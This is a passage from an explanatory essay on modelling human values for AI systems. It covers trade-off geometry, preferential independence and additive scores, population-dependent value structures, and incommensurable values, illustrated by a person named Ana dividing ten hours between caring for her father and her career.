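Young's claim that the trade-off vanishes at 90 degrees is true for a developer who wants to raise one value and leave the other unchanged. A developer who wants to raise both must still divide one budget between them, and the formula becomes $s^2+c^2=B^2$. This is a quarter circle, the same shape as Ana's frontier with square-root returns, because the squares of her two benefits add up to ten.

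At 0 degrees, the formula gives $s=c$, so both values rise together and there is no conflict, though Young also calls the trade-off unavoidable there. The mistake also affects Young's "tax rate", which for a single capability is the squared cosine. Like the independence penalty in Multi-Value Alignment, the tax rate ignores the sign, so it is 1 for both identical and opposite directions.

Holding a third value fixed can create a conflict between two orthogonal ones. Suppose benevolence and security are at a right angle, and each has a cosine of 0.6 with tradition, which the developer wants to leave unchanged. By Young's formula, the effective angle between benevolence and security grows to 124 degrees, and the largest equal gain falls from 0.71 to 0.37. If one of the cosines with tradition were −0.6 instead, the effective angle would shrink to 56 degrees, but the largest equal gain would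 stay at 0.71, because a constraint only removes options. Young describes such cases as a strict improvement in the trade-off, which is true only when gains are measured against what the constraint still allows.

The angle matters in this case because it determines what is feasible. Young's limit on length represents a common training penalty on how far a model's outputs drift from the original model's. The limit describes what one edit can do to a model, not what Ana can do with her week.

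### When separate scores can be added

Both of Ana's totals are valid only if she can score care and career separately and add the results. The condition that allows this is preferential independence, which means that a person's preferences about some values don't depend on the levels at which the other values are held fixed.

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give a simple example in which one attribute can't be scored independently of another. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no single set of scores for the wines can be right for both meals.

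Some trade-offs between values can't be represented by adding a separate score for each value. Suppose a therapy chatbot can give a patient a warm but vague answer or a cool but frank one. Its designers might prefer the frank answer for a patient who is doing well and the warm one for a patient in danger. If they add separate scores for warmth, frankness and the patient's safety, the safety score adds the same amount to both answers. The total then favours the same answer for every patient, so no set of separate scores can reproduce the designers' preferences.

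*Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu, 1959) was an early mathematical treatment of independent factors of choice. Bouyssou and Pirlot set out the modern result. If at least three values matter to a person and every subset of them is preferentially independent, additive scores exist under a few further conditions. The person must rank all options consistently, a large enough change in one value must be able to outweigh a change in another, and the levels must be fine enough to match changes exactly. With only two values, additive scores also require a condition named after G. Thomsen, whose geometric result Debreu built on.

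These scores have no natural zero, but they share a common unit. A weight depends on the unit its attribute is measured in, so Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute is more important. Ana's weights of 2 and 1 are per hour. If she counted her career time in minutes, its weight would have to fall from 1 to 1/60. A survey rating of 5 for benevolence and 4 for achievement therefore doesn't give an exchange rate between them. It is better to ask which changes would cancel out. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a consultant choosing an office accepts five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rises from 70% to 78%.

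Statistical independence is about which things occur together, while preferential independence is about what someone wants. If a waiter picks the wine at random, it is statistically independent of the main course, but the gourmets still care about the pairing. Conversely, Ana can score care and career separately even if the two are strongly correlated in the population.

Additive scores require a stronger condition when outcomes are uncertain. In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013) imagine someone who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. For certain outcomes, adding 2 points for health and 1 for wealth gives the same ranking. But suppose the person faces one gamble in which all four outcomes are equally likely, and another that gives both or neither with equal chances. Each gamble offers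 a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so the additive scores rate them the same. Their expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, because this person values having both more than the sum of the utilities of having each alone.

*Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* points out that most rating procedures assume independence, often implicitly. A developer who adds a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score also makes this assumption. Making the two directions orthogonal, or the two scores uncorrelated, doesn't justify adding the scores.

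### What each geometry loses

Putting two opposed values at the ends of one axis loses how much a person cares about them overall. Suppose the axis records stimulation minus tradition. Someone who rates both 5 and someone who rates both 1 land at zero. They would also split ten hours between new experiences and family customs in the same way. But give them a third option, rest, which both rate 3. If the ratings serve as weights and returns follow the square root, the best hours are proportional to the squares of the weights:

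| Person | New experiences | Family customs | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates both 5 | 4.2 hours | 4.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Rates both 1 | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 8.2 hours |

If the two people differ only in how they use rating scales, it is right to treat them alike. Otherwise the space needs a second coordinate, such as the sum of the two ratings.

An axis can also hide differences within a single value. In *Freedom in Mass Values*, Gustavsson analysed survey data from ten affluent Western countries and found that support for freedom had two dimensions, where scholars had usually assumed one. Support for "negative" freedom went with openness to diversity and disrespect for rules, while support for "positive" freedom went with more respect for rules. A single freedom score would group together people who differ in how much they respect rules.

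Orthogonal axes have the opposite weakness, because they don't show that two targets usually conflict. On these axes, a model one standard deviation above average on both openness to change and conservation looks as ordinary as one that is high on one and low on the other. But if scores are jointly normal with the correlation of −0.73 from the 104-country surveys, people near the high-low profile are about 23 times as common as people near the high-high profile. A developer who asks for both should therefore test situations in which openness and conservation conflict. A developer who prefers orthogonal axes could store the correlations in a separate table.

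A structure learned from one population can misrank another's compromises. Suppose an assistant knows that a user rates openness 4, one standard deviation above the average of 3, and has to guess the user's rating of self-transcendence, which has the same average and spread. In a population where the circle is round, the best linear guess is 3. In one where it is as flat as Slovakia's was in 2008, the correlation is about −0.71 and the best guess is 2.29. The user is choosing between two volunteer projects:

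| Project | Openness | Self-transcendence | Total, round circle | Total, flat circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre group | 6 | 4 | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| Food bank | 4 | 7 | 37.0 | 32.0 |

The assistant recommends the food bank if it learned from the first population and the theatre group if it learned from the second, although it has the same information about the user in both cases. Asking the user how much they care about helping others would be better than guessing from either population.

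Even accurate value priorities may not be enough to predict which policies people favor, because the same value can support different policies in different places. *What's Driving the Public?* (Kulin and Seymer, 2014) examines how politicians' framing of issues in each country affects the link between people's values and their political attitudes.

### Values without a common measure

Ana's weights imply that some amount of career progress would make up for an hour less with her father. Pluralists object that some values have no common measure, so there may be no such amount. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. But Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says philosophers use the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

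The best-known argument for incommensurability uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. No single score can therefore represent these judgements.

The argument isn't conclusive, because the careers' true ranking might be hard to know, or "better" might be too vague to rank them. Chang argues that the careers could be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

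A right angle would represent incommensurable values poorly, because perpendicular vectors still have lengths that anyone can compare or add. The Pareto frontier is more compatible with incommensurability, because finding it never requires comparing care with career. A pluralist can accept that wasting two hours is a mistake and still deny that weights of 2 to 1 identify the right split.

Raz also suggests that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain exchanges. Many people would be indignant if they were offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks companionship is possible partly because people refuse to put a price on it. Ana might react similarly if an assistant asked her to price an hour with her father, and the assistant would learn something about her values from her refusal to answer.

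Ana still has to decide how to spend her ten hours. The economist Amartya Sen and Raz both hold that a choice can be justified if no available option is better, even when the chosen option isn't best. On this view, Ana may reasonably choose either the 8–2 split or the even one, and an assistant should show her both instead of presenting its own weights as the answer.

This rule can go wrong over a series of choices if an assistant checks each new plan only against the current one. It could move Ana from eight hours of care and two of career to four of care and five of career, since neither plan is better on both values. It could then move her to seven of care and two of career for the same reason, leaving her worse off than when she started. The philosopher John Broome answers that a person who chooses one option over another also chooses it over anything worse than the rejected one, unless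 they repudiate the earlier choice. The assistant should therefore remember the plans Ana has had or turned down, and ask whether she has changed her mind before offering a worse version of one of them.
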